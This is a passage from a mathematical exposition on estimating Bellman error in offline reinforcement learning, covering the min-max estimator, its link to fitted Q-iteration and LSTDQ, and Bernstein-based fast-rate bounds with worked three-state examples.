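The choice still matters in practice because one of the two functions may be much simpler than the other. In the family $(0.45,\ x,\ 1-x)$, the image under $T$ is always $(0.45, 0, 1)$, so the subtraction form needs only that one function in its helper class. The residual is $(0, x, -x)$, so the dual form needs a whole line of functions $(0, c, -c)$. Its expected objective is then $0.4(2cx - c^2)$, and the maximum, at $c = x$, is again $0.4x^2$. The dual form has the advantage when the candidates are complicated but nearly correct, because their residuals are close to zero everywhere.

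Dai and colleagues also allow partial subtraction by multiplying the helper's loss by a weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1, where $\eta = 0$ gives the squared TD loss and $\eta = 1$ removes all the noise. In the three-state family, $\eta = 0.5$ moves the minimiser from 0.274 to about 0.189, so half the correction removes less than half the bias. Partial subtraction can still be sensible when the helper fits poorly and introduces its own errors. On Swimmer, a simulated task with random transitions, an intermediate weight did best.

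### The plug-in form

The most direct approach is to treat the fitted helper as an estimate of $Tf$. Let $\hat g_f$ be the function in $G$ with the smallest loss on the targets built from $f$. The plug-in estimate is the average squared distance between the two functions:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(f(s_i,a_i) - \hat g_f(s_i,a_i)\right)^2.$$

Farahmand and Szepesvári proposed an approach of this kind in 2011 for choosing among value functions, and later experiments have tested it for that purpose. Like the subtraction form, it needs a helper class that contains $Tf$. Its estimate can't be negative and is easy to interpret, because it compares the candidate with a prediction of what the candidate should be.

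We can relate the two estimates by expanding the square:

$$\hat L(f;f) - \hat L(\hat g_f;f) = \frac1n\sum_i (f-\hat g_f)^2 + \frac2n\sum_i (f-\hat g_f)(\hat g_f - y_i).$$

If $G$ is a linear class that contains $f$, the last term is zero, because the errors of a least-squares fit are orthogonal to every function in the class. The two estimates are then equal on the rows used for fitting.

They differ when the regression is inaccurate. Suppose that the helper misses $Tf$ by a function $e$, so $\hat g_f = Tf + e$, and that we evaluate both forms on a large amount of fresh data. The subtraction form gives $\mathcal{E}(f) - \|e\|_\mu^2$. The plug-in form gives

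$$\|f - Tf - e\|_\mu^2 = \mathcal{E}(f) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(f-Tf)\,e\right] + \|e\|_\mu^2.$$

The middle term is proportional to $e$ rather than $e^2$, so it is usually the larger problem when $e$ is small. Take the candidate $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$, whose Bellman error is 0.1, and suppose that regularisation has moved the helper from $(0.45, 0, 1)$ to $(0.45, 0.1, 0.9)$. The subtraction form gives 0.096, an error of 0.004. The plug-in form gives $0.4 \times 0.4^2 = 0.064$, an error nine times as large.

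### Fixed points of fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration uses the same regression in a different way. It starts from some $f_0$ in $F$, builds targets from it, and takes the best fit in $F$ as $f_1$. It then builds targets from $f_1$, and so on:

$$f_k = \arg\min_{f\in F}\hat L(f;f_{k-1}).$$

A fixed point is a function that is its own best fit, so another round returns it unchanged. Chen and Jiang prove that when $G = F$, fixed points and the min-max problem are related as follows:

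- If the smallest value of $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ over $F$ is zero, the function that achieves it is a fixed point of fitted Q-iteration.
- If fitted Q-iteration reaches a fixed point, that function solves the min-max problem.
- If the smallest value is positive, no fixed point exists, and fitted Q-iteration oscillates.

With $G = F$, the estimate $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f)$ is at least zero. It equals zero exactly when no function in $F$ has a smaller loss than $f$ on the targets built from $f$, which is the definition of a fixed point.

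Two functions are enough to make fitted Q-iteration oscillate in the three-state process. Suppose $F$ contains $f_1 = (0.675, 0, 0.5)$ and $f_2 = (0.225, 0.5, 1)$, and data is unlimited. The two functions fit the rewards equally well over $L$ and $R$ combined, so the regression chooses between them based only on their values at $s$. Targets built from $f_1$ have mean $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$ at $s$, which equals $f_2(s)$. Targets built from $f_2$ have mean $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$ there, which equals $f_1(s)$. Fitted Q-iteration therefore alternates between the two functions forever. Both have an estimated Bellman error of $0.6 \times 0.45^2 = 0.1215$.

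The min-max problem still has a solution here (two, because of the tie), and Chen and Jiang describe the min-max method as the more stable of the two. But a solution with a clearly positive $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ is unreliable, and neither function in the example is close to the true Q-function. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that fitted Q-iteration will find a fixed point when there is one. Jiang and Xie cite a classic example in which the policy-evaluation version diverges even with infinite data and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the true Q-function.

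### The closed form for linear classes

Suppose that $F$ and $G$ are the same linear class, $f_\theta(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi$ is a vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ a vector of weights. Suppose also that we are evaluating a fixed policy $\pi$, so the targets are linear in $\theta$ as well. Define three averages over the log:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad \hat A = \frac1n\sum_i\phi_i\left(\phi_i - \gamma\phi_i'\right)^\top, \qquad \hat b = \frac1n\sum_i\phi_i r_i.$$

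Here $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of the state and action in row $i$, and $\phi_i'$ is the average feature vector at the next state under $\pi$.

The TD errors of $f_\theta$ form a vector with one entry per row. Least squares splits this vector into a part that the features can explain and an orthogonal part that they can't. The best helper has exactly the unexplained part as its error, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the subtraction leaves the squared length of the explained part. In terms of the averages, if $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible,

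$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f_\theta) = \left(\hat A\theta - \hat b\right)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\left(\hat A\theta - \hat b\right).$$

The objective no longer contains an inner maximisation and is a convex quadratic function of $\theta$. If $\hat A$ is invertible, its minimum is zero, at $\hat\theta = \hat A^{-1}\hat b$.

This is also the solution of least-squares temporal difference learning for Q-functions (LSTDQ), an established method with a different motivation. LSTDQ chooses the weights so that the TD errors have zero correlation with every feature. Antos and colleagues proved that the two solutions are the same, so their guarantees for modified Bellman residual minimisation also apply to LSTDQ.

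An example with one feature, $\phi = (0.45, 0, 1)$ in the three-state process, shows the effect of the correction. The true parameter is $\theta = 1$. With unlimited data, $A$ and $b$ are both 0.2, so LSTDQ returns $\theta = 1$. The squared TD loss is $0.1215\,\theta^2 + 0.2(\theta-1)^2$. Its minimum is at $\theta \approx 0.62$, which understates every nonzero value by more than a third.

The estimate is inaccurate in this example except at $\theta = 1$, because the class is not complete. The image of $\theta\phi$ under $T$ is $(0.45\theta, 0, 1)$, which is a multiple of $\phi$ only at $\theta = 1$. The true Bellman error is $0.2(\theta-1)^2$, but the formula gives about $0.124(\theta-1)^2$. The minimiser is still correct, and LSTDQ has its own guarantee, which requires realizability but not completeness.

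The closed form doesn't extend to the Bellman operator for the optimal policy, because the maximum over next actions makes the targets nonlinear in $\theta$ even when the features are linear. Antos and colleagues therefore used the method inside policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for the result, and repeats. With linear classes, this becomes the established algorithm least-squares policy iteration.

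### Neural networks

With neural networks, there is no closed form for either step. For a given $f$ with parameters $\theta$, suppose that we have found the best helper $\hat g$. The gradient of the estimated Bellman error is then

$$\nabla_\theta\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) = \frac2n\sum_i\left[\left(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\right)\nabla_\theta f(s_i,a_i) - \gamma\left(f(s_i,a_i)-\hat g(s_i,a_i)\right)\nabla_\theta f(s_i')\right].$$

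Changes in $\hat g$ contribute nothing to first order, because $\hat g$ already minimises its own loss. The first term is the gradient of an ordinary regression on fixed targets, and fitted Q-iteration uses only this term. The second term accounts for how the targets change with $f$. It depends on the helper, so each update of $f$ requires an up-to-date helper, which means running one regression inside another.

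Dai and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges for general differentiable function classes, but only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which may not be the global minimum. The theorem also assumes that the inner regression is solved exactly. When the helper is itself a neural network, they prove only the weaker result that the two networks approach a local equilibrium, where neither can improve by a small change. *Sharp Analysis of Smoothed Bellman Error Embedding* (2020) improves on the original guarantees for learning from a fixed log.

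In the paper's experiments, SBEED earned more reward than three established algorithms on five simulated control tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. The results show that a min-max objective of this kind can train neural networks. They are weaker evidence about offline learning, because the algorithm kept collecting new data as its policy improved.

Fitted iteration remains the common practice. Deep Q-networks, for example, approximate it by building targets from a slowly changing copy of the network. Jiang and Xie acknowledge some reported successes with min-max methods but describe the methods as difficult to tune. Researchers have spent years making fitted methods reliable and have put much less work into min-max methods. Even an algorithm whose theory relies on the estimated Bellman error may use fitted updates when implemented with neural networks, and Jiang and Xie point out that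 its guarantees then no longer apply.

Most of this difficulty comes from minimising over $f$. An analyst who only wants to compare twenty trained networks needs just twenty ordinary regressions, one for each set of targets. But if a helper hasn't trained for long enough, its loss is too large and the estimated Bellman error is too small. This underestimate is largest for candidates whose image under $T$ is hard to learn, so a bad candidate of this kind can rank above a better one.

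## From estimated to true error by Bernstein's inequality

The estimated Bellman error $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f)$ comes from a finite log, so it differs from the true error $\mathcal{E}(f)$ by chance. Anyone who uses it to accept or reject a candidate needs to know how large that difference can be. When the classes $F$ and $G$ are finite, the answer has a fairly short proof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies a bound on its true error, provided that $Tf$ is in $G$,

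$$\mathcal{E}(f) \le 2\,\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) + \frac{28}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n},$$

and a bound on its estimate,

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) \le \frac32\,\mathcal{E}(f) + \frac{28}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n},$$

where $\Lambda = \ln(4|F||G|/\delta)$. The bound on the true error says that a small estimate can be trusted. The bound on the estimate says that a good candidate will get a small one.

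The proof assumes $n$ independent transitions, functions in $F$ and $G$ with values between 0 and $V$, and rewards between 0 and $(1-\gamma)V$. The target $y = r + \gamma f(s')$ and its conditional mean $Tf$ then also lie between 0 and $V$. The proof follows the main steps of Chen and Jiang's, which is longer because it also allows for approximation errors.

### The loss difference for one candidate

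Fix a candidate $f$. The estimator subtracts the loss of the best helper, which depends on the log and is therefore awkward to analyse. The proof starts by subtracting the loss of $Tf$ instead. Nobody can compute $Tf$ from the log, but it is a fixed function, so ordinary results about averages apply. For a single row, let

$$X = (f-y)^2 - (Tf-y)^2 = (f-Tf)(f+Tf-2y),$$

with $f$ and $Tf$ evaluated at $(s,a)$. We need the mean, range and variance of $X$.

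The mean of $X$ is $L(f;f) - L(Tf;f)$. The loss of $Tf$ is exactly the noise in the targets, so $\mathbb{E}[X] = \mathcal{E}(f)$.

Both squares in the definition lie between 0 and $V^2$, so $X$ lies between $-V^2$ and $V^2$.

For the variance, note that $f+Tf-2y$ is never larger than $2V$ in absolute value. Therefore $X^2 \le 4V^2(f-Tf)^2$, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) \le \mathbb{E}[X^2] \le 4V^2\,\mathcal{E}(f).$$

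This relation between variance and mean is the most important step in the proof. As a candidate's Bellman error approaches zero, so does the variance of $X$. If $f = Tf$, then $X$ is zero in every row, no matter how noisy the targets are.

In the three-state process, all values and targets lie between 0 and 1, so we can take $V=1$. For the candidate $(0.45,\ x,\ 1-x)$, $X$ is zero on rows from $s$, because the candidate agrees with $Tf$ there. It is $x^2$ on rows from $L$ and $R$, which make up 40 per cent of the distribution. The mean of $X$ is therefore $0.4x^2$, which equals the true Bellman error. The variance is $0.24x^4$, well below the limit of $1.6x^2$.

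### Applying Bernstein's inequality

Bernstein's inequality bounds how far a sample average strays from its mean, and the bound is tighter when the variance is small. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a convenient version, which they call Bennett's inequality after a close relative. Let $\bar Z$ be the average of $n$ independent copies of a variable $Z$ with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta'$,

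$$\mathbb{E}[Z] - \bar Z \le \sqrt{\frac{2\operatorname{Var}(Z)\ln(1/\delta')}{n}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{3n}.$$

The same bound holds for $\bar Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]$. Our variable $X$ has a range of length $2V^2$ instead of 1, which multiplies the last term by $2V^2$.

Write $\bar X_f$ for the average of $X$ over the log, which equals $\hat L(f;f) - \hat L(Tf;f)$. Choose $\delta'$ so that $\ln(1/\delta') = \Lambda$, and insert the variance bound:

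$$\mathcal{E}(f) - \bar X_f \le \sqrt{\frac{8V^2\,\mathcal{E}(f)\,\Lambda}{n}} + \frac{2V^2\Lambda}{3n}.$$

The unknown $\mathcal{E}(f)$ now appears on both sides. To get it out of the square root, we use the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, $\sqrt{ab} \le a/2 + b/2$, with $a = \mathcal{E}(f)$ and $b = 8V^2\Lambda/n$. The square root is then at most $\mathcal{E}(f)/2 + 4V^2\Lambda/n$. Since $4 + 2/3 = 14/3$,

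$$\left|\bar X_f - \mathcal{E}(f)\right| \le \frac12\,\mathcal{E}(f) + \frac{14}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n},$$

where each direction of the inequality has its own failure probability $\delta'$.

The same argument works for any variable that is at most $c$ in absolute value and whose second moment is at most $L$ times its mean. *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) states this as a general lemma. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample average differs from the mean by at most half the mean plus $(c+L)\ln(2/\delta)/n$. Here $c = V^2$ and $L = 4V^2$, so the lemma would give a constant of 5 in place of $14/3$.

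The split between the two terms is a choice. Using a tenth of $\mathcal{E}(f)$ instead of half would lower the factor of 2 in the bound on the true error to about 1.1, but raise the constant $28/3$ to about 23.

### Covering every candidate at once

So far we have fixed $f$ before looking at the log. An analyst who chooses $f$ by its estimate could pick a candidate whose estimate is small by luck, so the inequalities have to hold for all candidates simultaneously.

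By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The proof bounds an upper and a lower deviation for each $f$ and one further deviation for each pair $(f,g)$, which makes $2|F| + |F||G| \le 3|F||G|$ bounds in total. With $\ln(1/\delta') = \Lambda$, each bound fails with probability at most $\delta/(4|F||G|)$, so the probability that any of them fails is below $\delta$.

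The pairs are necessary because each candidate has its own regression targets, and the logged data determine which helper fits them best. Including the pairs increases $\Lambda$ only modestly, since class sizes enter through a logarithm. Increasing $|F|$ from $10^6$ to $10^{12}$ adds only 13.8 to $\Lambda$. Infinite classes and dependent rows require a different way of counting, but the variance argument stays the same.

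### The step that needs completeness

Rearranging the deviation inequality gives

$$\mathcal{E}(f) \le 2\bar X_f + \frac{28}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n}.$$

The average $\bar X_f$ still contains the unknown $Tf$. If $Tf$ belongs to $G$, it is one of the functions that compete to be the best helper, and the winner's loss can't be higher:

$$\min_{g\in G}\hat L(g;f) \le \hat L(Tf;f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar X_f \le \hat{\mathcal{E}}(f).$$

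Replacing $\bar X_f$ with $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f)$ proves the bound on the true error. **This is the only step in the whole derivation that uses $Tf \in G$.**

Without this assumption, the estimate may be small even when the true error is not. Suppose the helper class contains only the candidate $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$ itself. The candidate's estimated Bellman error is then exactly zero on every log, although its true error is 0.1.

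### Why the helper cannot overfit by much

Bounding the estimate requires an argument in the other direction. The best helper can overfit, so we need to show that its squared loss on the log is only slightly lower than that of $Tf$.

For a helper $g$, the variable $(g-y)^2 - (Tf-y)^2$ has the same form as $X$, with $g$ as the predictor. Its mean is $\|g-Tf\|_\mu^2$, and its variance is at most $4V^2$ times that mean. Bernstein's inequality and the same split give

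$$\hat L(Tf;f) - \hat L(g;f) \le \frac{14}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n} - \frac12\|g-Tf\|_\mu^2.$$

A helper far from $Tf$ has a larger expected loss than $Tf$, so it can fit the data better only if the noise outweighs that difference. The advantage of any helper over $Tf$ is therefore at most $(14/3)V^2\Lambda/n$. In the three-state process, the helper's average advantage on the targets of the true function was about $0.2025/n$, which is also proportional to $1/n$.

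The estimated Bellman error is $\bar X_f$ plus the best helper's advantage over $Tf$. We have shown that $\bar X_f$ is at most $\tfrac32\mathcal{E}(f) + (14/3)V^2\Lambda/n$, and adding a bound on the advantage gives the bound on the estimate.

This half of the proof does not require $Tf$ to be in $G$. Even if the helper class $G$ does not contain $Tf$, an analyst can still reject candidates, because an estimate above $(28/3)V^2\Lambda/n$ implies that $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is positive and $f$ is not the true value function. Accepting a candidate because its estimate is small requires completeness.

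### The bound for the minimiser

Let $\hat f$ be the function in $F$ with the smallest estimated Bellman error, and assume realizability as well as completeness. The true Q-function, written $Q^*$ here, is then one of the candidates and has $\mathcal{E}(Q^*) = 0$. Its estimate is at most $(28/3)V^2\Lambda/n$, and the estimate for $\hat f$ can't be larger. The bound on the true error now gives

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \le 2\cdot\frac{28}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n} + \frac{28}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n} = \frac{28\,V^2\Lambda}{n}.$$

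We can reduce the constant from 28 to $56/3$, or about 18.7, because $X$ is always zero for $Q^*$. The estimate for $Q^*$ therefore consists only of the helper's overfitting, which is at most $(14/3)V^2\Lambda/n$.

If the true Q-function is not in $F$, the same steps work with the best available candidate:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \le 3\min_{f\in F}\mathcal{E}(f) + \frac{28\,V^2\Lambda}{n}.$$

The double-sampling guarantee of Duan and colleagues has no factor of 3 and doesn't need completeness, but its remainder shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

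An error of order $1/n$ in a squared quantity is called a fast rate. The typical size of the residual, $\|\hat f - T\hat f\|_\mu$, is then of order $1/\sqrt n$. Chen and Jiang believed they were the first to establish the fast rate for the min-max estimator. Antos and colleagues had obtained a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for the residual in a closely related setting, although they also handled infinite classes. Reducing the residual by a factor of ten takes 100 times as much data at the fast rate, compared with 10,000 times as much at the older rate.

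### Comparison with Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a variable and ignores its variance. For $X$, whose range has length $2V^2$, it gives a deviation of

$$2V^2\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{2n}}.$$

With $V = 1$, a million functions in each class, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 100{,}000$, we have $\Lambda = \ln(8\times10^{13}) \approx 32$. The remainder in the Bernstein bounds, $(28/3)\Lambda/n$, is about 0.003, while the Hoeffding deviation is about 0.025. Reducing the Hoeffding deviation to 0.003 would require about 7 million rows of data.

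Under realizability, the Bernstein argument with the improved constant bounds the minimiser's Bellman error by 0.006. The same argument with Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker bound of 0.051.

The Bernstein bound is not always tighter, because it doubles the estimate before adding its remainder. Here, $2\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) + 0.003$ is smaller than $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) + 0.025$ only when the estimate is below about 0.022, which is the range that matters for identifying a good candidate.

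The gap arises because Hoeffding's deviation equals the square-root term of Bernstein's inequality with a variance of $V^4$, the largest possible for a variable between $-V^2$ and $V^2$. The variance of $X$ is at most $4V^2\mathcal{E}(f)$, which is much smaller for a good candidate. The table below gives Bernstein's bound on the distance between $\bar X_f$ and $\mathcal{E}(f)$ in the same example, before splitting the square root.

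| True Bellman error | Bernstein deviation | Hoeffding deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0018 | 0.0253 |
| 0.01 | 0.0053 | 0.0253 |
| 0.1 | 0.0162 | 0.0253 |
| 0.25 | 0.0255 | 0.0253 |

At a Bellman error of 0.25, the variance bound reaches $V^4$ and the advantage is gone.

Maurer and Pontil point out that the variance in bounds of this kind is usually unknown. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents their solution, the empirical Bernstein inequality, which estimates the variance from the sample but has a larger $1/n$ term. The derivation above doesn't need this inequality, because it bounds the variance by a multiple of the quantity we want to bound.

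The empirical version is still useful for checking a single candidate. An analyst can fit a helper $\hat g$ on one part of the log and compute the differences $(f-y)^2 - (\hat g-y)^2$ on $m$ fresh rows. Their mean is $\mathcal{E}(f) - \|\hat g-Tf\|_\mu^2$, which is never more than $\mathcal{E}(f)$. If $\bar W$ is their average and $\hat v$ their sample variance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

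$$\mathcal{E}(f) \ge \bar W - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat v\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} - \frac{14V^2\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}.$$

For the candidate $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$, suppose the fitted helper is $(0.45, 0, 1)$ and 400 of 1,000 fresh rows come from $L$ or $R$. The average difference is 0.1, so the Bellman error is at least 0.072 with 95 per cent confidence. The method works for any helper, although a poor one gives a weaker bound.

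### Why the uncorrected loss has no fast rate

The squared TD loss is also an average of bounded variables. Each $(f-y)^2$ lies between 0 and $V^2$, so its variance is at most $V^2$ times its mean. But this mean is $L(f;f)$, which includes the noise in the targets. When the Bellman error goes to zero, the noise remains, and the variance generally does too.

For the true function in the three-state process, the squared TD error has a mean of 0.1215, all of which is noise, and a variance of about 0.0098. If we knew the exact noise level and subtracted it from the squared TD loss, the result would have the correct mean, zero, but a standard deviation of about $0.099/\sqrt n$, because only the rows from $s$ are noisy and their share varies between logs.

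When $f = Tf$, subtracting the loss of $Tf$ on the same rows leaves exactly zero. When $f$ is close to $Tf$, most of each row's noise cancels because it enters both losses. The subtraction therefore removes much of the random fluctuation as well as the bias. Estimating the noise from a separate log would remove the bias but leave fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$.

With deterministic rewards and transitions, the squared TD error equals $X$ in every row, so the uncorrected loss has the same fast rate.

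### No additive $1/n$ bound for every candidate

It is tempting to summarise these results by saying that the estimated and true Bellman errors differ by at most a constant times $V^2\Lambda/n$. This is false for candidates with a large Bellman error. Under completeness, the derivation gives

$$\left|\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) - \mathcal{E}(f)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{8V^2\,\mathcal{E}(f)\,\Lambda}{n}} + \frac{16}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\Lambda}{n}.$$

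The right-hand side is of order $1/n$ only if $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is of that order. For a candidate with a fixed positive Bellman error, the square-root term dominates, and the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

The following example shows that this isn't a weakness of the proof. Let $F$ contain the true function $(0.45, 0, 1)$ and the candidate $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$, and let $G$ contain only the true function. Realizability and completeness both hold, because $T$ maps both candidates to the true function. On the targets built from $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$, the helper makes no errors, so the estimated Bellman error is exactly 0.25 times the share of rows from $L$ and $R$. This share is a sample proportion with mean 0.4, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about $0.12/\sqrt n$. That is 12 times as large as $1/n$ for a log of 10,000 rows and 122 times as large for a million rows. The ratio keeps growing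 with $n$, so no constant multiple of $1/n$ bounds the standard deviation for every $n$.

Jiang and Xie state the additive version in equation 11 of their survey, where the two errors differ by at most order $V^2\ln(|F|/\delta)/n$ for all $f$ in $F$. We should read this as shorthand for the two multiplicative bounds, with their factors of 2 and $3/2$. Jiang and Xie's conclusion about the minimiser still holds, because it only uses the bounds for the true Q-function and for a candidate with a very small estimate.

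The distinction matters for ranking. With the numbers above, the theory can separate candidates with Bellman errors of 0.001 and 0.1. It can't guarantee the right order for candidates with errors of 0.10 and 0.11, because each estimate may be off by 0.016 or more.

### The constants of Xie and colleagues

Xie and colleagues prove two analogous theorems that apply to a class $\Pi$ of policies at once. Each policy $\pi \in \Pi$ has its own operator $T^\pi$ and its own estimate $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi)$, and the helper class is $F$ itself. Let $\ell = \ln(|F||\Pi|/\delta)$.

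Their Theorem A.1 is about the best candidate for each policy. Let $f_\pi$ be the function in $F$ whose Bellman error under $T^\pi$ is smallest in the worst case over the state-action distributions that policies in $\Pi$ produce, and let $\varepsilon_F$ be an upper bound on that error. Then

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f_\pi,\pi) \le \frac{139\,V^2\ell}{n} + 39\,\varepsilon_F.$$

The theorem gives a threshold for the version space, the set of candidates with small estimated Bellman error. With this threshold, the set always contains the best approximation of $Q^\pi$. The pessimistic method for choosing a policy depends on this guarantee.

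Theorem A.2 guarantees that the candidates in the set are good. If $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi) \le \varepsilon$, then

$$\|f-T^\pi f\|_\mu \le V\sqrt{\frac{231\,\ell}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{F,F}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{F,F}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon_{F,F}$ measures how far completeness fails and is zero when it holds exactly.

This theorem bounds the norm of the residual rather than its square. We can put the earlier derivation in the same form by treating the Bernstein inequality for $\bar X_f$ as a quadratic inequality in $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(f)}$ and solving it. Under completeness,

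$$\|f-Tf\|_\mu \le \sqrt{\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f)} + 3.05\,V\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{n}},$$

with a negative estimate replaced by zero. In terms of the norm, the factor of 2 in front of the estimate disappears.

The printed constants are unreliable, though the errors don't affect the rate. The terms in the last step of the proof of Theorem A.1 add up to 149, not 139, and a step in the proof of Theorem A.2 has 13 where its inputs imply more than 20. If realizability and completeness are exact and the union bound also covers the policies in $\Pi$, the derivation above proves both statements with smaller constants.

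The constants do matter for a real log. In the numerical example, with a single policy, $\ell$ is about 16.8. The threshold from Theorem A.1 is then about 0.023, and Theorem A.2 guarantees a Bellman error of at most 0.12 for every function that passes it. With a threshold of $(28/3)V^2\Lambda/n$, the derivation above lowers this bound to 0.009. Using Hoeffding's inequality for both steps gives a bound of 0.051, which is also below 0.12, so at 100,000 rows the constants in the two theorems more than cancel the benefit of the fast rate.

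## Infinite classes, many policies and dependent data

The bounds so far assume finite classes, a single Bellman operator and independent rows. A value function with adjustable weights belongs to an infinite class, so $\ln|F|$ is infinite. An algorithm that improves its policy has to evaluate candidates under many operators, and real logs consist of trajectories, whose rows are usually dependent. The variance argument still works in these settings, but $\Lambda$ gets larger, and the effective number of rows is sometimes much smaller than $n$.

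### Covering numbers

The simplest substitute for $|F|$ is a covering number. An $\varepsilon$-cover of $F$ is a finite subset such that every function in $F$ is within $\varepsilon$ of some member of the subset at every state and action. The covering number $N(F,\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest such subset. We apply the finite-class bound to the cover and then add the error from approximating each function in $F$ by a member of the cover.

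Let $\tilde f$ be the member of the cover nearest to $f$. Their predictions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and their targets by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Since all values lie between 0 and $V$, replacing $f$ by $\tilde f$ changes the squared TD loss by at most $4V\varepsilon$, and the true Bellman error by at most the same amount. The loss of any fixed helper changes by at most $2V\varepsilon$, because only the targets move. Under completeness, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

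$$\mathcal{E}(f) \le 2\,\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) + \frac{28}{3}\cdot\frac{V^2\ln(N(F,\varepsilon)/\delta)}{n} + 16V\varepsilon.$$

The size of $G$ doesn't appear, because this direction of the bound only compares each $\tilde f$ with $T\tilde f$. Bounding the estimate from above requires a cover of $G$ as well, since a rich helper class can overfit.

With $\varepsilon = V/n$, the rounding term is $16V^2/n$, which is usually much smaller than the statistical term. In the three-state process, the candidates $(0.45,\ x,\ 1-x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1 form an infinite class, but for $n = 100{,}000$ a cover needs only 50,000 values of $x$. The logarithm of 50,000 is 10.8, which is less than the logarithm of the size of a class of a million unrelated functions.

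For linear functions $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most $L_1$, a standard count gives

$$\ln N(F,\varepsilon) \le d\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{2L_1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The logarithm of the class size therefore becomes roughly the number of features times $\ln n$. Xie and colleagues use this to replace their finite-class threshold with one of order $V^2 d\ln(nL_1L_2/(V\delta))/n$, where $L_2$ limits the weights of the policies they consider. With 50 features, $L_1 = V = 1$ and 100,000 rows, the logarithm of the covering number is about 610, and the statistical term in the bound above is about 0.057. For a network with a million parameters, the same calculation would require well over 100 million rows to bring the bound below $V^2$, and the bound is uninformative above that value.

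### Targets that change with the candidate

Each candidate defines its own regression targets, so a uniform bound has to hold for all of these regression problems at once, whereas in ordinary regression it only has to cover the predictors.

This affects how we can measure the distance between functions. Regression theory often measures it under the data distribution, which permits much smaller covers than using the largest difference over all states. But the regression targets also depend on $f$'s values at next states, which may rarely appear as current states in the data. If the three-state log had no rows from $L$, two candidates that differed only at $L$ would be identical under $\mu$ but produce different targets at $s$.

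Closeness at every state and action rules this out. It also handles the maximum in the optimal Bellman operator, because if two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, so do their maxima over actions. Jiang and Xie therefore describe the extension to such covers as feasible, and say that the union over $f$ in the target is difficult to handle with other complexity measures.

### Rademacher complexity

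Duan and colleagues take on that difficulty with Rademacher complexity, the measure from their double-sample theorem. For random inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and independent random signs $\sigma_i = \pm1$, its formal definition is

$$\mathcal{R}_n(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

Their Theorem 5.4 is about the min-max estimator. The setting is the same as for double samples, with a helper class $G_h$ added for each step. Let $\epsilon$ bound the squared distance from any image under $T$ to the helper class. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

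$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \le \min_{f\in F}\mathcal{E}(f) + \epsilon + cH^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + c\sum_{h=1}^H\left(\mathcal{R}_n(F_h)+\mathcal{R}_n(G_h)+\mathcal{R}_n(\max F_{h+1})\right).$$

Compared with the double-sample theorem, the new terms are $\epsilon$ and the complexity of the helper class. The last complexity term accounts for the moving targets and uses the distribution of next states instead of $\mu$. We can bound it by $\sqrt2$ times the number of actions times the complexity of $F_{h+1}$, measured with actions drawn uniformly. This factor matters little when there are four actions, but it makes the bound too loose to be useful when there are thousands.

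For most familiar classes, these complexities shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so the theorem loses the fast rate. This happens because the supremum runs over the whole class, including bad candidates that the estimator would never select. Local Rademacher complexity restricts the supremum to functions within a squared distance $r$ of a reference function, usually the best one. The complexity shrinks with $r$, and the critical radius, which sets the size of the error, is roughly the value at which the complexity equals $r$.

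For example, in the three-state process, the class $(0.45,\ x,\ 1-x)$ has an ordinary complexity of about $0.25/\sqrt n$. The squared distance from the truth is $0.4x^2$, so keeping it at most $r$ restricts $x$ to at most $\sqrt{r/0.4}$. This smaller class has a complexity of about $0.4\sqrt{r/n}$. Setting that equal to $r$ gives a critical radius of about $0.16/n$.

Duan and colleagues work out both quantities for several classes. Up to constants:

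| Class | Rademacher complexity | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
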